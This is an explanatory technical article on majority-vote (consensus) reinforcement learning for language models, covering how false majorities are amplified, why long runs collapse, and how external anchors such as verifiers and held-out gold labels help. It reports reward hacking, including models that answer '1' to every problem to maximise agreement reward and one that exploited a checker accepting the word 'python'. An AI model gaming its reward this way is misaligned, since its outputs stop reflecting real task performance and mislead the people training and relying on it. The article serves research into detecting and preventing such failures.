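# External anchors that keep consensus training from reinforcing systematic errors

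## How training on majority votes locks in a wrong answer

Consensus training is a way to improve a large language model on problems without supplied answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program counts the final answers, and training makes the most common answer more likely. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which each output receives a numerical reward and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely.

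Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code normally needs an answer key or a program that can check the work. Answer keys cost money, and for problems at the edge of human ability there may be nobody who can write one. A majority vote among the model's own attempts needs only computing time. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that the majority answer was right more often than the average single attempt on three mathematics test sets, so training on the majority answer can improve the model.

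A model makes a systematic error when it gives the same wrong answer on most of its attempts at a problem. That answer is a false majority. It wins the vote and earns the same reward as a correct answer would, because nothing in the vote distinguishes the two. Training then strengthens the error. Random errors lose the vote because they are scattered over many different answers.

### One round of training

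*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described test-time reinforcement learning, which has become the standard case. The method got its name because they trained on the test problems themselves, without the answers.

In each round, the model writes multiple complete answers to one problem, with enough randomness that they differ. Each complete answer is called a sample (many papers say "rollout"). A program extracts the final answer from every sample, and the most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. A sample that ends in the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and any other sample gets 0. Training then changes the model's parameters slightly, and the next round takes a new vote with the updated model. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 samples per problem for the vote and used 32 of them for the parameter update.

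That update usually follows group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each sample against the other samples for the same problem. The score of sample i, its advantage, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

where r_i is the reward of the sample, the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of samples with a positive advantage and lowers that of samples with a negative one. Suppose that of 20 samples 11 give the same wrong answer, 7 give the right answer and 2 make assorted other mistakes. The mean reward is 0.55. Each of the 11 gets an advantage of about +0.90, and each of the remaining nine gets about −1.11. The seven right samples lose exactly as much as the two stray mistakes.

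The early gains were still large. Zuo and colleagues ran the loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, using the 2024 problems from AIME, an American contest for secondary-school students. The accuracy of a single answer rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Across four benchmarks, with a separate run on each, the average rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, though the score on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Current models score far higher, and these figures are now mainly of interest because of the method that produced them. On one benchmark, the trained model's average single answer was more than 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which is possible because the vote improves as the model does. On MATH-500, which consists of 500 competition-style problems, the learning curve was close to that of a model trained on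 the correct answers to the same problems.

Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained a smaller model on each level separately. The accuracy gains shrank with difficulty, from 45 points at the easiest level to 17 at the hardest.

On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those from gold labels (answers known to be correct from a source outside the model). Zuo and colleagues call their explanation the "Lucky Hit". A wrong pseudo-label still correctly gives 0 to every sample with a different wrong answer. Most of the rewards were therefore correct, because the model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up just 16.6% of the total.

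That 92% overstates the quality of the signal. On a problem with a false majority, the only accurate rewards are the zeros given to stray mistakes, and the advantage formula gives those samples the same score as the right answer. Only samples with the false majority answer gain probability. The figure also depends on how scattered the wrong answers are, and training on agreement removes that scatter. In the group of 20 above, only the two stray mistakes receive the correct reward, so reward accuracy is 10%.

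### Two ways for a vote to go wrong

A majority-vote pseudo-label can be wrong for two reasons, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate formally in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They call the answer that would win with unlimited samples the population majority. The first reason is chance variation, where an answer the model gives less often wins the vote because the number of samples is limited. The second is bias, where the population majority is itself wrong, so drawing more samples would not correct the label.

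Their formulas cover the simplest case, a problem with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single sample is right, and m the number of samples. The probability that the vote departs from the population majority is then at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

and this shrinks fast as m grows. If ρ is above one half, a departure is the only way for the vote to be wrong, and more samples cure the problem. If ρ is below one half, a departure is the only way for the vote to be right, and more samples cure that too.

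If a model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 5 samples is right about 68% of the time, and a vote of 65 samples about 95%. If the model is right 40% of the time, the same votes are right about 32% and 5% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the vote's error rate over a set of problems approaches the share of problems on which ρ is below one half. Adding samples or more problems of the same kind does not lower this limit.

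Most real problems allow more than two answers, so a wrong answer can win the vote with less than 50% of the samples if it is more common than the right one. When a model is right 35% of the time, the right answer wins comfortably if the mistakes are all different, but loses if 55% of the samples make the same mistake.

The experiments fit the theory, which predicts only that more samples per problem will make training steadier. Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 samples per problem on a set of 83 contest problems, and the larger groups gave steadier pseudo-labels and progress. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the number of samples from 8 to 64 in a modified form of consensus training. Each training step took five times as long, and the average score over nine benchmarks stayed at 34.4%.

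The size of the majority doesn't reveal the bias either. A wide margin means that a new set of samples would probably produce the same winner, which is also true when the model is confidently wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that bias in the population majority is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. Their own method addresses only chance variation.

### Why the majority keeps growing

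A wrong pseudo-label is damaging because the next round of training tends to confirm it rather than correct it. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show why. They start from the usual objective for this kind of training, the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a regularisation weight β.

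Suppose that in each round one could optimise this objective completely, with the pseudo-label held fixed and the current model as the reference. The solution has a simple form. The probability of every sample that ends in the pseudo-label grows by a factor of e^(1/β), and then all probabilities shrink together until they add up to one. If p is the share of the majority answer before the round, its share afterwards is

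p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. All that matters is which answer was ahead.

Take a problem on which the model gives one particular wrong answer 55% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and other wrong answers 10% of the time. With β = 1 the factor is e, about 2.72, and three full updates give these shares:

| | False majority | Right answer | Other answers |
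| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| After round 1 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| After round 2 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| After round 3 | 96% | 3% | 1% |

The right answer starts as a strong second and becomes rare. It stays 3.5 times as common as the other minority answers, but that doesn't stop its share from shrinking. If the right answer had started with 55%, the same arithmetic would have raised it to 96%. The early gains of consensus training come from such cases. Training amplifies whatever preference the model started with, an effect He et al. call sharpening.

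Their theorem gives the limit of the process shown in the table. It assumes that the same answer wins the vote in every round, which holds with enough samples, and that each update raises the majority's share. They also checked both assumptions empirically. Under these assumptions, the majority answer's share converges to 100% and every other answer's share goes to zero. Among the samples that reach the majority answer, the different lines of reasoning keep their initial proportions, so training adds no new way of solving the problem.

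The theorem assumes that each round moves the model all the way from p to p_new. A real parameter step moves it only part of the way, so the majority answer's share could in principle keep rising by ever smaller amounts and level off below 100%. The stated convergence rate, at which a small dissenting share shrinks by a factor of e^(1/β) per round, also assumes the full update.

The derivation also assumes that the penalty applies to each round's change from the previous round's model. In practice, it often applies to the change from the original model throughout the run. With the original model as the reference and β = 1, the false majority in the example would stop growing at 77%. But the weights used in practice are much smaller. Shafayat and colleagues use 0.001 and Ye and colleagues use 0.005, and at those values the same formula gives a stopping point indistinguishable from 100%. A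 penalty heavy enough to hold back false majorities would hold back true ones equally.

He et al. tested for sharpening by training a small model on one problem at a time, for 25 problems. They rewarded the model's confidence instead of using a vote, but they treat the two alike in their theory. In 22 of the 25 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

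GRPO penalises a right answer more heavily as it becomes rarer. Suppose that 31 of 32 samples agree on the wrong answer and one is right. The right sample gets an advantage of about −5.6, against −1.1 in the earlier group of 20, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which has shrunk. Once all 32 agree, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Ye and colleagues describe this as an absorbing state. Only the weak pull of the regularisation term still moves the parameters, and no disagreement remains from which a correction might come.

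### What happens in long runs

Sharpening happens on each problem separately. Across a whole training set, true accuracy rises at first, then in many runs collapses while the consensus reward keeps rising.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 competition problems known as DAPO-17k, once with majority votes and once with gold labels. For a while, the majority-vote run matched or beat the gold-label run on three contest benchmarks. Then its reward kept rising while its benchmark scores and the share of rewards that were correct fell. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, regularisation and number of samples, and tried four other rewards based on the model's own confidence. Performance eventually degraded in nearly every setting. When they combined all the choices that had helped, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, roughly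 four passes through the data.

They suggest that the pattern may be a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. Their evidence is good, but the pattern has exceptions. In a comparison of four models, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had already been trained for reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct to the end of the run. Runs on small training sets also avoided failure. How well a model's initial preferences match the correct answers seems to determine when it fails. Across seven models, those that lasted longest under consensus training also gained most from ordinary training with gold labels.

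Shafayat and colleagues had seen the same curve a year earlier with a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a different update rule. Their rule subtracts the average reward of the other samples but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the division in GRPO is not the cause. On the DAPO problems, their run peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final performance of training with gold labels. Then the reward and the distance from the original model both jumped, and accuracy on the held-out tests fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer "1".

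Giving every problem the same answer is a rational end point for the objective, as they point out, because the reward measures agreement among samples and identical answers agree perfectly. On a hard set of problems, a model can learn this policy more easily than it can learn to solve each problem correctly.

Ye and colleagues recorded the decline in more detail. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 problems, with eight samples for each. During training, the mean reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, close to the maximum of 2, which includes a point for correct formatting. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. In the last 50 steps nearly every sample answered "1", which is the correct answer to about 2.4% of the problems and accounts for the remaining accuracy.

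Ye and colleagues trace the convergence to parameters that all problems share, since independent errors would not all have landed on one number. When "1" wins the vote on a problem, training raises its probability there. Because every problem uses the same output parameters, "1" also becomes slightly more likely on the others. It then wins a few more votes, which raises its probability further. Their proof simplifies considerably, treating the answer as one choice from a fixed list and setting regularisation aside in its main step, but the measurements support the same conclusion.

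The regularisation even helps to explain where the damage appears. It charges for changes token by token, a token being a word or fragment of a word. Rewriting a long chain of reasoning is expensive, and changing the few tokens of the final answer is cheap. In the voting runs the answer tokens drifted away from the original model much faster than the reasoning did. One sample shows the result very clearly. The problem asks for the sum of the two values of x at which a curve has vertical asymptotes. The model solves the quadratic correctly, adds the two roots, writes −5/3, and then gives its final answer as 1. (Ye and colleagues' remedy is to exclude the answer tokens from the update.)

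With a stronger model, the decline comes later and is milder. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on majority votes for ten passes through the data, its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%, 1.2 points below where it started.

Collapse is also far from certain in short runs. Wang and colleagues ran the method of Zuo and colleagues on 30 combinations of model and benchmark, fixing the training length in advance and reporting the final result rather than the best one during training. Three of the 30 runs collapsed. In another, accuracy on a mathematics subset of the MMLU-Pro benchmark dropped from 39.5% to 10.9%. Most of the rest improved. They also show a collapse of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 2025 AIME problems. The pseudo-labels were almost all wrong from the start, but agreement among samples still climbed towards 100% as accuracy fell to zero from the untrained model's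 0.8%. The drop was small, but the rising agreement matters because somebody watching only the votes would have thought the model was steadily improving.

All of these collapses occurred in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading systems. A stronger model has fewer false majorities on any given set of problems, so it would probably take longer to collapse on that set. But the reason to train without gold labels is to use problems that are hard for the model being trained, and false majorities reappear on those problems.

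### What an external anchor can do

An external anchor is any signal from outside the trained model's own votes that people use to correct, veto, outvote or measure the consensus. It may be another model, the result of running a program, a formal proof, a retrieved document, a gold label or an audit on problems kept out of training. He and colleagues make a similar distinction between intrinsic and external rewards. They argue for external rewards because a compiler or proof checker is equally reliable whether the model being checked is strong or weak, whereas a vote changes with the model. They also count a model grading its own arithmetic as external, which is a weaker case because training changes the grader along with the solver.

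Anchors differ greatly in how much they can do about a false majority, as the problem with shares of 55%, 35% and 10% shows.

An anchor can at most supply the right answer. When a gold label replaces the pseudo-label, the reward goes to the right answer, which started with 35% of the samples. Three full updates with β = 1 raise its share to about 59%, then 80%, then 92%. This is the same sharpening as before, applied to a different answer. It works only if the model gives the right answer at least occasionally, because an answer that it never gives can't earn a reward.

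A veto has a more modest effect. A verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, rejects the winner of the vote. If the trainer then drops the problem, the model learns nothing from it and the shares stay where they were, so the mistake does not grow. A verifier that can easily test every sample, not only the winner, will find the right answer among the 35% and so in effect supplies labels.

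Another possibility is to add votes from a second model. Suppose the first model gives the right answer 35% of the time and its most common wrong answer 55% of the time. If a second model contributes as many samples and gives the right answer 60% of the time and that same wrong answer 20% of the time, the right answer wins the pooled vote by 47.5% to 37.5%, and the pseudo-label is now correct. But if the second model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, the wrong answer wins by 52.5% to 37.5% and is the most common answer from both models. The second model's overall accuracy matters less than whether it makes the same mistakes on the same problems.

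An anchor can also be used only to monitor training. The trainer holds out some problems with gold labels and tests the model on them at intervals. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their held-out tests, and that 1% of the DAPO problems, fewer than 200, was enough to locate the peak. These tests don't change the rewards, so the wrong answer on the example problem would still go from 55% to 77% and then to 96%. The trainer would learn only that accuracy on other problems had begun to fall, in time to stop and go back to an earlier copy of the model.

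## Whether wrong votes cancel out without an outside check

An external anchor requires money or computing time, and consensus training may not need one. The calculation in which a false majority grew from 55% to 96% of the samples covered a single problem. Real training uses hundreds of problems at once, and they all change the same parameters. If the errors on different problems change those parameters in unrelated directions, most of their effects will cancel.

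*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that this is what happens. It starts from a result by Zuo and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own votes and saw the accuracy of its majority answer on MATH-500 rise from 66.4% to 85.2%. The single-problem calculation can't explain this gain, because sharpening keeps the leading answer to each problem in the lead and so would not by itself make the majority answer more accurate. What the model learned on some problems must have corrected its answers to others.

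### A wrong label hardly moves its own problem

For each problem in a batch, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which is the change in parameters that would make the rewarded samples more likely. It then adds up these gradients and makes one combined change.

Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the resulting change in a problem's answers came from its own gradient. The share was 0.09% to 0.38% on two Qwen3 models with 64 to 128 problems in a batch, and 0.83% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 64. Problems overlap so much that a small step along a problem's own gradient changed its output less than twice as much as a step along another problem's gradient.

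In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems compared. To a first approximation, the update computed from the votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76, so the rest of the batch usually outweighed a wrong label even on the mislabeled problem itself.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

The argument compares two updates computed from the same samples, one using majority votes and the other using gold labels. Wilson and colleagues split the vote update into a part that points along the gold update and a part M at right angles to it:

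G_vote = (1 − s)·G_gold + M

The number s is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so it costs time but doesn't send the model anywhere new. M is the misdirection, and it does. Its size relative to the gold update is R = |M| / |G_gold|, and it obeys

R² = w·a²·(1 + (wB − 1)·c_e) / (1 + (B − 1)·c_g)

Here B is the number of problems in the batch, w is the share of them with a false majority, and a is the ratio of the typical size of the error on one such problem to the typical size of one gold gradient. The error coherence c_e is the average alignment between the errors of different problems, which is 0 if the errors point in unrelated directions and 1 if they point in the same direction. The same average for the gold gradients is c_g.

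The formula comes from the way arrows add. A sum of arrows in unrelated directions grows like a random walk, in proportion to the square root of their number. Arrows that share a direction eventually grow in proportion to the number itself. If c_e is zero, a larger batch therefore makes the gold signal outgrow the errors, and R falls towards zero however many labels are wrong. If c_e is above zero, R has a floor that no batch size removes:

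R → w·a·√(c_e / c_g)

Suppose 30% of the problems in a batch of 256 have false majorities, a is 1 and c_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.22, and it falls to 0.08 in a batch ten times as large. If the errors are as coherent as the gold gradients, R is 0.35 in the small batch and 0.31 in the large one, which is already close to the floor of 0.30.

### What the gradients look like on five models

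To test this, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every sample, so they could recompute the update under any reward without drawing new samples. They compared updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite directions.

The ceiling for the cosine is the agreement between gold updates from two halves of the problems, rather than 1, because even gold updates differ when they come from different problems. A standard correction for noise then estimates what the cosine between the vote and gold updates would be in a very large batch.

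| Model | Gold against gold | Votes against gold | Estimated cosine, very large batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The votes agree with gold about as well as gold agrees with itself, though the estimates for the two Llama models are uncertain by about ±0.07. Estimates above 1 are due to sampling error.

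The coherence figures support the same conclusion. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment between gold gradients was 0.022 for problems where the majority answer was correct and 0.0066 for problems where it was wrong. The average alignment between the errors of the vote was 0.0004 and 0.0002, respectively, about what a completely random reward produces.

These comparisons leave out some of the most important problems, those on which all 16 samples are wrong. Gold labels reward none of these samples and so produce no gradient, but training on the vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. The main comparison dropped all such problems, along with those on which every sample was right, and kept 164 of the 256. When Wilson and colleagues put the dropped problems back as a check, the estimated cosine for a very large batch changed only slightly, to 0.985, but misdirection in the actual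 batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update. By the decomposition above, that lowers the cosine in that batch from about 0.93 to about 0.89.

Part of the agreement may also come from answer formatting rather than mathematics. At the first training step, the program could extract an answer from only 67% of Qwen3-4B-Base's samples, and both rewards are zero for the rest. Both updates therefore teach the model to write its answer where the program can find it.

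### Random flips and flips by a rule

The decisive control holds the error rate fixed and changes how the errors relate to one another. Wilson and colleagues took gold 0/1 rewards for samples from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped a fraction of them. In one version they chose the flips at random. In the other they used the same rule for every problem, flipping the rewards of the longest correct samples and the shortest wrong ones.

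| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine with gold, random flips | Cosine with gold, flips by length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips at a rate of 20% shrink the expected update to 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its size but don't change its direction. The length rule pushes towards short answers on every problem, so its errors add up. At a rate of 30%, the update points slightly away from the gold update.

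Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the same samples and had a cosine of 0.997. A learned reward model, which favours certain kinds of answer on every problem, had a cosine of 0.982, although its errors were even more coherent than the length rule's. Presumably much of its shared error lies along the gold direction, where it does no harm. Coherent errors are a warning sign, but the harm they do also depends on the direction of the shared part.

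Other work supports the distinction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that random mistakes by a verifier mainly change the speed of learning, as long as its decisions carry some net information. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one example they cite, from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

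Wrong rewards can do more damage in full training runs than the gradient comparison suggests. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards of 40% of problems flipped, against 75.9% with clean rewards, but that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. The shrinkage formula predicts only slower learning in both cases. They also describe results from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which used the model's own wrong answers as labels. These labels are much closer to false majorities than random flips are. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found training more stable when wrong votes were left out, which should have made no difference if they simply cancelled.

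### Twenty steps of training

A gradient describes only one point in training, so Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, once with gold labels and once with votes. Both runs used the same 256 problems at each step, and the main results are from step 20.

The agreement held over that period. At step 20 the votes produced 98% of the gold update, and misdirection had fallen from 0.43 to 0.24. Step 10 was odd because even gold agreed poorly with itself there, and Wilson and colleagues have no explanation. Training on votes also corrected some false majorities on problems the model had not trained on. Of 66 difficult MATH-500 problems with a false majority at the start, 13 had a correct one by step 20, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would change. Of 68 that started with a correct majority, three lost it.

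Even so, the two runs ended with different results on the full MATH-500. Single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with gold labels. Majority accuracy over 64 samples started at 0.747 and rose to 0.772 with votes, against 0.845 with gold labels. Votes thus produced about nine tenths of the gold-label improvement in single answers but only a quarter of the improvement in majorities. This shortfall matters for consensus training because the majority supplies the labels for the next round. Doubling the batch did not close the gap, so misdirection within each step is probably not the cause.

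The voting run also showed a small early sign of the divergence seen in long runs. On the training problems, the gap between the vote reward and true accuracy widened from 0.09 to 0.15, while with gold labels it stayed at 0.09 to 0.10.

Wilson and colleagues then asked whether the errors made at different steps were related. Across steps 3 to 11, the average cosine between the errors of two different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold updates. The accumulated error grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594, compared with 0.540 when the same errors were given random signs. The difference is small but statistically clear (p = 0.005), so the errors build up slightly faster than a random walk.

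The rule for adding arrows roughly predicts that, with an average alignment of 0.03, the shared part of the error would overtake the unrelated part after about 33 steps (1/0.03), which is longer than the run. If the alignments then stayed constant, the accumulated error would level off at roughly a tenth of the accumulated gold signal. An error of that size would hinder training but not make it collapse, which would require the errors to become more aligned as training goes on.

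Twenty steps are too few to rule that out. Wilson and colleagues say that agreement at each step does not establish that two runs will reach the same result. They trained only one model, with two runs per reward, and did not analyse the sharp rise in the randomness of the voting run's output after step 15. They expect errors to accumulate when the same problems are repeatedly reused, but by step 20 the run had used only about 5,100 of its 29,000 problems, so no problem had to be repeated.

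### Small training sets do not collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own votes, using training sets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the smaller sets were repeated more often. Surprisingly, training stayed stable on sets of up to 128 problems and collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Across three random seeds, it never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

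Repetition alone would have produced the opposite pattern. The model trained on each problem in the smallest set 600 times, each problem in the 512-problem set about 37 times, and each problem in the largest set little more than once.

He and colleagues then built an extreme case from 32 problems on which the most common answer among 64 samples was wrong and held more than 40% of the votes. One or two votes were right in a few early steps, and none were after step 100. The model grew steadily more consistent in its wrong answers, as sharpening predicts, but its scores rose on two separate contest sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

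Their explanation is that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems through small, local changes without altering its general behaviour. With 32 problems, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was only 0.057 after 600 steps. With 512 problems it was about twice that, which seems a modest difference between a stable run and a collapse.

Cancellation can hardly explain why training on the set of 32 false majorities did not harm the model, because the same wrong labels return at every step and there are few correct ones to outweigh them. It is also hard to see how wrong labels could have taught the model to solve contest problems, so the gain must have come from something other than the correctness of the labels.

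### Some models improve under almost any reward

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already shown how large such gains can be. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with rewards of very different quality and tested it on MATH-500.

| What the training rewarded | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The gold label | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
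| The majority answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Samples chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues took the majority answer from 64 samples on each problem, kept only the problems where it was wrong, and rewarded a model for giving that wrong answer. The model improved, but it improved nearly as much when samples were rewarded at random, which gives no information about correctness. The result is therefore weak evidence that false majorities do no harm, and mostly measures how readily this model improves under any reward. In the same experiments, Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

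Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to more than 90%, even under useless rewards. In a later version of *Spurious Rewards*, they trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping can favour whatever the model was already likely to do.

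Others suspect that the models had seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B also improves under incorrect rewards and suggests that memorised answers may be the cause there too, although the signs of memorisation were weaker. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models Shao and colleagues tested, the weak and spurious rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and gold labels had a clear advantage.

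Researchers have not settled on either explanation. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is. The effect is also not entirely confined to Qwen, since *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports high accuracy after some random-reward runs on OLMo models taken from the middle of their training.

This weakens the case for doing without an anchor. He et al. used a Qwen model for the small-set experiments, and Wilson et al. used one for their training runs. In the survey by Gupta and Joshi, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen. So a rise in a Qwen model's mathematics score under consensus training is weak evidence that the votes were good enough, unless a run with random rewards does clearly worse. This problem affects the gradient comparison less, because that comparison includes two Llama models and because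 a random reward has no average direction in it.

### How a shared direction can take over

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a theory of why training collapses on large training sets but not on small ones. Like Wilson and colleagues, Ding starts from the fact that all problems share parameters, but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion.

In Ding's model every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The model's preference on a problem is a logit z, the logarithm of the odds of answering plus. At z = 0 the two answers are equally likely, and at z = 0.5 the probability p of plus is 62%. The model draws three samples and rewards the majority. On average, this moves z in proportion to

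F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

In ordinary sharpening, F is positive when plus is ahead, negative when minus is ahead, and close to zero once the model is nearly certain.

The coupling comes from writing the logit of problem i as

z_i = u_i + λ·v

Each problem has its own parameter u_i, and all problems share the parameter v. This shared parameter could represent a preference for short answers or for a particular number, such as the "1" that came to dominate the answers in Ye and colleagues' runs. The coupling λ sets how strongly v affects each answer.

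Suppose half the problems lean towards plus and half towards minus, all with the same confidence a. Their pushes on v cancel exactly. Now suppose random sampling shifts every logit by a small amount w towards plus. The problems leaning towards plus then push v with strength F(a + w), and those leaning towards minus push it the other way with strength F(a − w). Averaged over all problems, the net push is about F′(a)·w, where F′ is the slope of F. When the slope is positive, the net push is in the same direction as the shift, so the shift grows.

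The slope is positive as long as |z| is below 1.317, meaning the model gives its preferred answer less than 79% of the time. Training amplifies a shared bias on problems where the model is undecided and dampens it where the model is confident.

Collapse is therefore a race. With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets 1/N of the training signal, but v collects the signal from every problem. With η as the learning rate, confidence and the shared shift change at the rates

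da/dt = (η/N)·F(a)

dw/dt = η·λ²·F′(a)·w

More problems slow down individual sharpening and leave the shared shift as fast as before. Dividing the second equation by the first and adding up the growth until the problems leave the undecided range gives the total amplification. The shift grows by a factor of e^Λ, where

Λ = λ²·N·ln(F* / F(a))

and F* = 0.0962 is the value of F at the edge of that range. The training set collapses if the amplification is enough to turn the initial noise into a shift that overrules the minority. In simulations the tipping point was at Λ ≈ 2.6, roughly a thirteenfold amplification. The critical number of problems is then

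N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ²·ln(F* / F(a)))

For a coupling of 0.1 and an initial confidence of 0.5, p is 0.622 and F(a) is 0.0576. The logarithm of 0.0962/0.0576 is 0.514, so N_c is 2.6 / (0.01 × 0.514), or about 506 problems. Simulations with these settings gave a fitted threshold of 536. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ding took the 2.6 from a set of simulations that included these. The better evidence is that roughly the same constant works across the whole set. Its fitted values ranged only from 2.1 to 3.6, while the critical number ranged from 60 to 8,740.

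The threshold also falls near the range of 128 to 512 in which He and colleagues saw a shift from stability to collapse. That closeness means little, because nobody has measured λ in a language model, and halving it would move the threshold to about 2,000.

Above the threshold, the simulated runs behaved much like the long runs of language models. The vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance with two answers. Models that began outside the undecided range never collapsed, even with ten times as much training. Using GRPO with 16 samples per problem instead of three raised the critical number to 1,557. Adam, the optimiser used for most language models, raised it further.

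The theory also includes an effect that counteracts collapse. When a model generalises, greater confidence in its answer to one problem can increase its confidence in its existing answers to others, even when those answers differ. If this effect is strong enough, training does not collapse, however large the training set is.

### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding tested the theory on a very small neural network, a two-layer Transformer (the type of network behind most language models). Its task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained it briefly with correct labels, to between 82% and 92% accuracy, and then switched to majority votes.

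In this network, at least, the shared direction causes the collapse, and the clearest evidence comes from removing it. Ding ran the network a second time on each input with the two halves swapped and subtracted the two outputs, which cancelled any push common to all inputs. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed, with up to 2,048 training problems. When Ding added back a shared bias at a strength at least comparable to a problem's effect on itself, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

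The unmodified network collapsed more often with more problems. One version collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more.

The theory was much worse at forecasting individual outcomes. Ding measured the couplings before the voting began and used them to predict which combinations of network and training-set size would mostly collapse. The forecasts were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%, though the forecasts ranked the runs well by risk. But one network started out so confident that, according to the theory, the shared shift had essentially no room to grow, and it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The couplings in some networks changed quickly during training, which the theory does not allow for.

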